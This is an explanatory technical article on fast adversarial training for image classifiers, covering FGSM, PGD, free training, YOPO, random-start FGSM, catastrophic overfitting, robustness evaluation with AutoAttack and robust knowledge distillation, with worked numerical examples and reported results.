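# Fast Adversarial Training with Single-Step Attacks and Its Use in Robust Distillation

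## Adversarial training, its cost, and knowledge distillation

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network classifier resist small, deliberate changes to its input. An attack alters each batch of training images so that the network is likely to misclassify them, and the network then learns from the altered images. The attack usually takes several times as much computation as the learning. Fast adversarial training reduces this computation, often by shortening the attack to a single step, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of nearly all robustness to stronger attacks. In robust distillation, a small network acquires robustness by imitating a large robust one. This also usually involves attacks during training, so the same shortcuts apply.

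### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. A fixed perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change. Most research on fast adversarial training limits the change to each pixel separately, and the usual budget for small colour images is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the sum shifts by about 0.96, although no single pixel has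 changed visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

The standard statement of what adversarial training should achieve comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss, normally cross-entropy. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the loss stays small even at the inner maximum, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image.

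Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so every practical method approximates it with an attack. The methods differ mainly in how accurate the approximation is and how much computation it takes.

### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest common approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels and moves each pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

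x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the permitted set so that the result must also be a valid image, so a pixel at brightness 3 that an attack lowers by 8 stops at 0. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and a number after the name gives the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten.

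A two-pixel image shows how the two attacks can part ways. Let the pixels be 120 and 60 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8, and suppose that changing them by a and b gives a loss of

L = 2 + 0.05a − 0.02b + 0.015ab

At the original image the gradient is (0.05, −0.02), with signs (+1, −1), so FGSM moves the image to (128, 52). A linear approximation gives a loss of 2.56 there, but the approximation omits the last term, which contributes −0.96. The true loss is 1.60, lower than the original image's 2.00, so the attack has made the image easier to classify.

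PGD with a step size of 2, started here from the original image, first moves to (122, 58), where the loss is 2.08. The gradient there is (0.02, 0.01), so the second pixel now has to increase instead of decrease, and the next step leads to (124, 60). On the fifth step the first pixel would reach 130, and the projection returns it to 128. After six steps the image is at (128, 68) with a loss of 3.20, the highest the budget allows. FGSM moved the first pixel in the right direction and the second in the wrong one, and it could not correct the mistake because it used only one gradient.

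PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss on real networks, but experiments suggest that it gets close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many different local maxima, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that attacks relying only on gradients would rarely do much better.

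### What a weight update costs

The computation an attack requires is easiest to count in passes, where one pass means running the network forward on a batch and then backward to obtain gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per weight update. K-step PGD training needs K + 1, because each PGD step needs a pass to obtain the gradient with respect to the image and the weight update needs one more.

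| Training method | Attack passes | Training passes | Total per update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The usual datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and the much larger ImageNet. Older work also uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The usual networks are ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, and a common student in distillation is MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch, or run through the data, takes 391 updates with batches of 128. Those updates require 391 passes in ordinary training, 782 with FGSM and 4,301 with PGD-10.

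Measured training times roughly follow the count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported 780 minutes for ordinary training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training, which is 6.9 times as long, compared with 8 times by the count. In more recent tests on ResNet-18, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) measured 6,954 seconds for 100 epochs of PGD training and 1,996 seconds for FGSM training. The difference on CIFAR-10 is now an hour or two, but PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet took nearly eight hours in the same tests.

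### Testing robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack must be named because a network that classifies an image correctly under one attack may still misclassify it under another. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, which became a customary test. All the attacks used the same perturbation budget, so the ten-point gap between FGSM and PGD-20 is due to the attacks alone.

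In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a network with plain FGSM, starting each attack from the unaltered image. The network reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

PGD can itself be too weak an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The loss can fail numerically when the network's raw scores, or logits, are far apart. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 5, 2 and 0. Multiplying them all by 100 changes no decision, but the probability of the first class becomes so close to 1, and the others so close to 0, that single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero. PGD computes its step from the sign of the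 gradient, which is then also zero, so the input stays at its starting point.

Their remedy was a loss that subtracts the highest other logit from the correct class's logit, divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and negates the result. For the logits above, this gives −(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = −0.6, before and after the multiplication. They also wrote a version of PGD, Auto-PGD, that halves its step size when progress stalls.

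AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on the ratio loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients at all.

The ensemble counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, and another from 31.4% to zero. On that second network, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the ratio loss left none. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues held up much better,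 with a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

Single-step methods can still score much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, a single-step method named SSAT scored 51.46% under PGD-50 and 38.33% under AutoAttack, a gap of 13 points, compared with two points for ordinary PGD training. A PGD score alone is therefore weak evidence for a fast method, and ranking fast methods by PGD score can put them in the wrong order.

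### Gradient masking

This kind of false robustness is usually called gradient masking. The gradients point the attack in the wrong direction, although adversarial examples still exist within the budget. The problem was already common when *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. PGD adversarial training did not show the problem. In 2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* still listed gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks.

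Athalye and colleagues gave several warning signs: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, or an attack without access to the network's weights does better than one with full access.

Some defences mask gradients by design, for instance by using operations that have no derivative. Single-step training can mask them unintentionally. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the training loss on FGSM examples can become small in two ways. Training equally rewards a network that becomes robust throughout the budget and one whose loss surface becomes so sharply curved around each image that one gradient step does not produce an effective attack, as in the two-pixel example.

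An ImageNet network trained with a single-step attack had a curved loss surface. Single-step examples computed on the network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, while examples transferred from a different, undefended network produced 36.3%, so the attack was more effective without the network's own gradients.

### Knowledge distillation

Adversarial training changes the inputs a network learns from, while knowledge distillation changes the targets. In distillation, a student network learns to match the outputs of a large, trained teacher network, which is usually larger than the student. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the modern form.

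An ordinary label names one correct class. A teacher's soft labels give a probability for every class, and the small probabilities carry information too. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a picture of a BMW has little chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far better chance than of passing for a carrot. A confident teacher puts these differences so close to zero that they hardly affect training. The remedy is a temperature t, which divides every logit zᵢ before the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

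pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/t)

Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a car, and an untrained student cannot yet tell cars from trucks:

| Class | Teacher's logit | Teacher, t = 1 | Teacher, t = 3 | Student's logit | Student, t = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 6 | 0.950 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.422 |
| Truck | 3 | 0.047 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.422 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.155 |

Raising the temperature to 3 leaves the teacher's order of classes alone but makes the resemblance to a truck large enough to learn from. The student's error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With p for the teacher and q for the student, it is the sum over classes of pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which here comes to 0.120. Many versions add the ordinary loss on the true label, with a weight λ to balance the two:

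loss = λ · t² · KL(p‖q) + (1 − λ) · cross-entropy(student at t = 1, y)

The factor t² compensates for the shrinking of the KL term's gradient as the temperature rises. The gradient with respect to a student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/t, and at high temperatures qᵢ − pᵢ also shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/t². In the example, the KL gradient on the car logit is −0.08 without the factor and −0.73 with it, while the true label's gradient on the same logit is −0.51. Without t², the true label would influence the student much more than the teacher would, and changing the temperature would also change their relative influence.

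On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one constant in its output layer, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about 3s only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

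### Why small networks need both

Phones, cameras and embedded controllers have little memory and power, so a network that runs on them has to be small. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), the WideResNet teacher had 20 times as many parameters as the MobileNetV2 student and needed 70 times as many multiply-add operations. The paper names self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as uses where efficiency and accuracy are not enough, because someone may have a reason to tamper with the input.

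Adversarial training works poorly for small networks because fitting a whole neighbourhood around each image takes more capacity than fitting the image alone. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting one class for every image, even though they learned well when trained on ordinary images. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the limited capacity of lightweight networks as the reason for using distillation.

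Ordinary distillation makes a network small and accurate without making it robust. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a normally trained ResNet-18, with 94.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, into a MobileNetV2 that reached 93.53%. Both scored zero under PGD-20. When they replaced the teacher with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which scored 44.46% under the same attack, the MobileNetV2 student reached 38.21% without training on any attacked images. Robustness did not transfer reliably from other teachers or on harder data, so robust distillation usually attacks the student's training inputs as well, which requires extra passes.

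## Replaying each batch to reuse gradients

A backward pass through a network can compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the input image. PGD training uses only the image gradient in the passes that build the attack, and only the weight gradient in the final pass that updates the network. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both gradients from every pass. The image gradient takes little extra computation, because the backward pass for the weights already reaches the first layer and only has to continue to the pixels.

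### Free adversarial training step by step

A useful attack needs several steps per image, but each shared pass provides only one. Free training therefore stays on the same batch for m passes in a row, a practice known as minibatch replay. For a run that would ordinarily last N epochs, with learning rate τ, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero, once, before training begins.
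2. Take the next batch of images x with labels y.
3. Run the network forward and backward on x + δ. This gives the weight gradient g_θ, averaged over the batch, and an image gradient gₓ for each image.
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ − τ · g_θ.
5. Update the perturbation with the gradient from the same pass: δ ← δ + ε · sign(gₓ), then project δ back into the budget as in PGD.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the batch has had m passes. Then return to step 2 without resetting δ, so that the new batch starts from the old batch's perturbation.
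7. Stop after N/m epochs.

The last step keeps the total computation the same as in ordinary training. With batches of 128, an ordinary CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs takes 200 × 391 = 78,200 passes and updates the weights once in each. Free training with m = 8 runs for 25 epochs and gives each of the 391 batches 8 passes per epoch, so it makes the same number of passes and weight updates. PGD-7 training needs 625,600 passes for that many updates.

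Each attack step is as large as the whole budget, whereas PGD takes small steps. Since δ starts at zero, each pixel can only change by −ε, 0 or +ε, and going from one extreme to the other takes two replays. In the earlier two-pixel example comparing FGSM with PGD, steps this large fail from a zero start if the weights stay fixed. The attack moves from (120, 60) to (128, 52), where both gradients change sign, and then keeps alternating between these two points. If the previous batch instead left a change of +8 on the first pixel and none on the second, the attack starts at (128, 60) and its first step reaches (128, 68), which has the highest loss within the budget. In real training the weights also change between steps, so the attack need not get stuck in such a cycle, but the starting point still matters.

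### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Shafahi and colleagues trained a WideResNet with several values of m and compared it with PGD-7 training. The times are for CIFAR-10:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | Minutes | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 | 78.84% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 | 69.20% | 15.37% |
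| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.64% |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.88% |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 | 59.27% | 25.15% |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.76% |

With m = 8, free training produced a slightly more robust network than PGD-7 training did, in about a seventh of the time. Raising m from 2 to 8 increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy, and raising it further to 10 lowered both. In plots, the loss around individual test images looked as smooth as it did for the PGD-trained network, which suggests that the robustness scores were not the result of gradient masking.

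The saving let Shafahi and colleagues train a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four GPUs in under 50 hours, whereas another group's robust network had required 128 GPUs. With a perturbation budget of 2/255 and m = 4, the ResNet-50 correctly classified 64.4% of clean images and 43.4% of images under a PGD-100 attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.0% and 0.04%.

Free training did not match PGD training in every setting. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, free training reached 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100, while training with only two PGD steps reached 36.3%. The free run took 3,016 minutes and the PGD run 10,435. Using a larger network nearly closed the gap, as a ResNet-152 with free training reached 36.0%. That run took roughly 7,200 minutes, about 2.4 times as long as free training on the ResNet-50 but still less than PGD training on it.

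### What replay gives up

PGD training computes all the attack steps on the same weights before updating them. Free training updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation comes from gradients of slightly older versions of the network. By the eighth replay, the attack has combined gradients from seven different sets of weights.

This may also have a benefit. In *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) studied the gap between a network's robust performance on training data and on test data, which is wider in adversarial training than in ordinary training. For T weight updates and n training images, they proved an upper bound on the gap that grows as (T/n)^c if the attack finds the worst perturbation every time, and as T^c/n for free training, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of epochs, T grows in proportion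 to n, so the first bound stays the same as n increases while the second shrinks. Upper bounds don't establish which gap is actually smaller, and c is larger for free training and rises with m, but free training also had a smaller gap in their experiments. Their version starts each batch from a random perturbation instead of carrying over the previous one, so the result applies only to the simultaneous updates.

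The carry-over is harder to justify. The perturbation computed for one image becomes the starting point for whichever image takes its place in the next batch. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, explains the choice by the existence of universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on many different images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason to expect a perturbation from one batch to suit the next, and they tested the idea separately from replay. FGSM training reached 42.37% accuracy under PGD-50 when each attack started from the previous batch's perturbation, and 44.01% when it started from random noise. Starting from zero had given 0.00%, so the old perturbation helped because it was not zero.

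The carry-over also means that the first of the m passes trains on a perturbation computed without the current images. This affects one in eight updates when m = 8 but half of them when m = 2, which may partly explain the low robustness at m = 2.

Another drawback of a large m is that the network goes through the data fewer times. The 200-epoch run above contains only 25 distinct passes over the images. Shafahi and colleagues warned of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier in training. This is unrelated to catastrophic overfitting. In the worst case they describe, all the informative images of one class fall in the first few batches, and the network then goes most of an epoch without seeing another. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) repeats the objection and proposes reusing gradient information from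 one epoch to the next instead of replaying batches.

To measure the damage from replay alone, Shafahi and colleagues repeated each batch m times in training without attacks. Accuracy fell sharply for large m but only a little for small m. Even at m = 16, it stayed above the clean accuracy of the PGD-7 networks on both CIFAR datasets, so forgetting was probably a minor problem at m = 8. On ImageNet the best setting was lower, with PGD-100 accuracy peaking at m = 4 and falling to 40.0% at m = 8.

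Sharing a pass can also interfere with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages from either the current batch or a stored running record. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, combined recycled gradients with the running record during the attack. The loss became undefined, and the paper conjectures that the attack and the weight update followed inconsistent gradients.

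### YOPO: attacking through the first layer

Another way to save computation is to shorten the attack passes themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, called their method YOPO after the title. It rests on the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. If f₀ is the first layer, the chain rule splits the image gradient into two factors:

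∇_δ L = p · ∂f₀(x + δ)/∂δ, where p = ∂L/∂f₀

The factor p describes how the loss responds to the first layer's output, and computing it takes a full pass through the network. The other factor involves only the first layer and takes very little computation. Zhang and colleagues derived the split from control theory, treating the layers as successive moments in a game between the network and the attacker. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard condition for optimal play, then links the perturbation directly to the first layer's weights only.

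YOPO-m-n computes p in a full pass and holds it fixed while it takes n attack steps through the first layer. It repeats this m times, adds up the weight gradients from the perturbations, and then updates the weights once. YOPO-5-3 updates the perturbation 15 times with 5 full passes, while PGD-10 updates it 10 times and needs 11 passes, including the one for the weight update.

The inner loop can reverse a step when the set of active units in the first layer changes. For example, let a be the change to one pixel, and let the first layer have two units with outputs max(0, a + 1) and max(0, a − 3). Suppose a full pass at a = 0 gives p = (0.2, −0.5), so the loss rises with the first unit and falls with the second. Only the first unit is active at a = 0 and a = 2, so the gradient is 0.2 at both points, and two steps of size 2 move a from 0 to 4. There the second unit is also active and the gradient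 is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the third step returns to a = 2 without another full pass. The inner loop cannot respond to changes in p, however, because p depends on the later layers. If the first layer is a plain convolution with no threshold, its derivative is constant, so all n inner steps go in the same direction and amount to one larger step.

On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported these results under PGD-20:

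| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |

The paper reports an overall speedup of four to five times over PGD training, and in this comparison YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast. Much of the difference comes from training length, since the PGD networks trained for 105 epochs and the YOPO networks for 40. Per epoch, PGD-10 took about 26 minutes and YOPO-5-3 about 12, a ratio of 2.2. YOPO-3-5 made as many attack steps as YOPO-5-3 but recomputed p less often and was almost five points less robust, so extra steps through the first layer did not make up for having fewer full passes.

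Zhang and colleagues described free training as essentially YOPO-m-1, except that YOPO waits until the end of the batch to update the weights. They warned that without this delay, the optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward, could build up across several perturbed copies of the same images and cause serious overfitting. Shafahi and colleagues nevertheless matched YOPO's best score, reaching 48.03% using free training with m = 10 and the same network type and batch size as YOPO.

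### Why single-step attacks largely displaced both

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM with a random start needs far fewer updates than free training, which outweighs its need for two passes per update instead of one. They tuned each method for speed, using low-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises from zero to a peak and then falls, and measured the time needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. FGSM took 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes. Free training with m = 8 took 17.4 minutes and made 10 passes over the data, equivalent to 80 ordinary epochs because it replays each batch eight times. PGD-7, the method free training was meant to replace, took 17.5 minutes, so free training's speed advantage over it disappeared once both used fast schedules.

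The learning rate accounts for part of this. Wong and colleagues used the highest peak learning rate at which each method still trained successfully, which was 0.2 for FGSM and PGD but only 0.04 for free training. On ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, FGSM and free training both reached 43%, but FGSM took 12 hours and free training took 52. Low-precision arithmetic alone would have cut the free training run to 39 hours. When they gave free training FGSM's full schedule and the same amount of computation at a budget of 4/255, it scored 27.8%, against 30.2% for FGSM. They had not tuned that schedule for free training, so a better one might close the gap.

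Stronger tests were also less kind to the replay methods. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, measured AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training | ResNet-18 | Hours | WideResNet | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-10 | 45.97% | 1.23 | 51.27% | 8.49 |
| Free | 36.00% | 0.33 | 41.19% | 2.31 |
| YOPO | 33.21% | 0.28 | 40.23% | 1.90 |
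| FGSM, random start | 42.95% | 0.22 | 0.00% | 1.67 |

The two replay methods, free training and YOPO, fell roughly 10 to 13 points short of PGD-10, although the original papers had reported parity. On ResNet-18, the single-step method was faster and more robust than either. Huang and colleagues found the same order of robustness on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, where all three methods took 108 to 115 hours. Robust accuracy was 43.58% for FGSM with a random start, 40.80% for free training and 29.56% for YOPO. On the WideResNet, however, catastrophic overfitting left the single-step network with no robustness, while free training and YOPO each kept about 40%.

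Free training remains in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to train its robust networks, and *SORA* includes it as a baseline with m = 8. Goldblum and colleagues adapted it to distillation under the name Fast-ARD. In the 2026 tests by Pan and Yao, free training scored about three points below a leading single-step method that took the same time.

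## Single-step attacks from a random start, and how they fail

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples when they introduced the attack in 2014, but for several years most researchers considered such training useless because attacks with several smaller steps broke the networks. PGD training became the standard method even though it required more computation. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues added a small random change to the input before the gradient step, but the networks still did not withstand full-strength PGD. Wong and colleagues revived single-step training in 2020 by making the random change larger.

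### FGSM with a random start

Free adversarial training also takes FGSM steps as large as the whole budget, yet it produces networks that resist PGD. Wong and colleagues suspected that it succeeds because its attack rarely starts from the unaltered image, and that any non-zero start would do. Later papers call their method FGSM-RS, for "random start". It treats each batch as follows:

1. Draw a change δ for every pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
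2. Run the network forward and backward on x + δ to get the image gradient.
3. Take one step: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)). The recommended step size α is 1.25ε, or 10/255 for a budget of 8/255.
4. Clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Run the network forward and backward on the new x + δ and update the weights.

This takes two passes per update, the same as plain FGSM training.

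In the earlier two-pixel example, plain FGSM lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.60 because it moves the second pixel the wrong way. A random start sometimes corrects this. With a budget of 8, the step size is 10. If the start changes the pixels by +3 and +1, the gradient there is (0.065, 0.025), so both pixels increase, and clipping leaves the image at (128, 68), where the loss reaches its maximum of 3.20. If the start changes them by −4 and +2, the gradient signs are (+1, −1), and the attack ends at (126, 52) with a loss of 1.74. About 30% of starts lead to a loss within 0.14 of the maximum. The attack draws a new start each epoch, so the network trains on a strong version of the image at least some of the time.

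The step size α also determines how many pixels end up at the edge of the budget. If a pixel's random start doesn't affect the sign of its gradient, the pixel ends up at the edge with probability α/(2ε). That is 50% for a step of ε, 62.5% for 1.25ε and 100% for 2ε.

Tramèr and colleagues' version starts each pixel at −ε/2 or +ε/2 and takes a step of ε/2, so a pixel can only end at −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on MNIST with ten random seeds each. The older version reached an average robust accuracy of 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs succeeded and others failed almost completely. A uniform start raised the average to 72.92%, and adding a full-size step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point. The full-size step didn't help without the uniform start.

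### Starting points and step sizes

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs with each combination of start and step size. They tested the networks against PGD-50 with ten random restarts. The last row shows PGD-7 training, which used the same speed techniques but ran for 40 epochs.

| Start | Step size | Stopped early | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
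| Zero | 8/255 | No | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Zero | 8/255 | Yes | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Previous batch | 8/255 | No | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| Random | 8/255 | No | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random | 10/255 | No | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random | 16/255 | No | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Random | 16/255 | Yes | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| PGD-7 training | – | No | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

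Robustness increased with the step size up to 10/255, but networks trained with steps larger than 11/255 had none. A random start alone is therefore not enough. Wong and colleagues said FGSM-RS was as effective as PGD training. That holds against the PGD results published in 2017, but their own PGD-7 run was 4.6 points more robust than FGSM-RS.

The robustness that FGSM-RS does achieve appears to be real. For two small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues used integer programming to calculate the exact share of test images that no permitted change could cause the network to misclassify. At a budget of 0.1 on a 0–1 brightness scale, this share was 96.8% after FGSM-RS training and 96.7% after PGD training. Exact calculation is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, but AutoAttack results also suggest that the robustness is real. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko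 and Flammarion (2020) measured FGSM-RS accuracy of 45.10% under PGD-50 and 42.80% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap for a network without gradient masking.

### How much of the speedup came from the attack

The six-minute CIFAR-10 run, which reached 45% robust accuracy, was nearly 800 times as fast as the original PGD-7 code, which took 4,966 minutes on the same type of graphics card. Most of this difference came from the same speed techniques, which cut PGD-7 to 17.5 minutes, 284 times as fast as the original code. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM-RS accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. An epoch took 105 seconds with PGD-7 and 25 seconds with FGSM-RS, close to the fourfold difference expected from the number of passes, but FGSM-RS needed 15 epochs to reach the target and PGD-7 needed 10.

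The 284-fold speedup comes from running fewer epochs and spending less time on each. The number of epochs fell from 205 to 10, mainly because of the cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises and falls. The time per epoch fell from 1,456 seconds to 105, partly because of half-precision arithmetic and partly because the original code trained a larger network.

The effect of half precision is easier to isolate on ImageNet, where it cut a 15-epoch FGSM-RS run on four cards from 14.6 hours to 12.1, about a sixth. Reducing the images to 160 pixels for the first six epochs saved more time, since those epochs took 20 minutes each, compared with 96 minutes for each of the last three, which used full images. The short schedule lowered clean accuracy. At a budget of 2/255, FGSM-RS was as robust as free training but classified only 60.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 64.4% for free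 training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% in the table show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, a sudden drop to zero in accuracy under PGD on the training data. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, gave a more general definition that covers any weak training attack and any stronger test attack. At some point in training, the network overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training images, so accuracy under the weak attack suddenly rises and accuracy under the strong attack suddenly falls, on both the training and the test images.

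Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, turned this into a rule for training logs. A run counts as collapsed if its PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while its FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

In a typical failure, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. For about the first 22 epochs, the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was a good substitute for the full attack. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have concluded that the network had become twice as robust.

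The collapse is fast but takes many batches. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed a similar run just before its collapse and tested it batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch. The network was robust for the first 140 batches and had lost all its robustness by batch 392, so the decline took a little over one epoch. In finer measurements from 2026, the steepest part lasted about 75 batches.

After the collapse, the single-step attack can make images easier to classify. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, trained a network with FGSM-RS for 200 epochs. It ended with 86.12% accuracy on clean images, 93.55% under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD-50. In a 60-epoch run, the figures were 78.58%, 99.62% and 0.00%. Higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images is a clear sign of collapse, but not every collapsed network shows it. In the same 60-epoch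 experiment, a network trained with plain FGSM finished at 93.22% on clean images, 31.67% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-50.

### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting, a different problem with a similar name, affects PGD training too. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises the loss on attacked test images. As in ordinary overfitting, the network fits its training data at the expense of new data, but this happens much less in ordinary training of deep networks.

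Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden loss of nearly all the network's robustness, on both training images and new ones. It differs from robust overfitting, in which the network gradually loses a few points of robustness on new images but remains robust on the training images.

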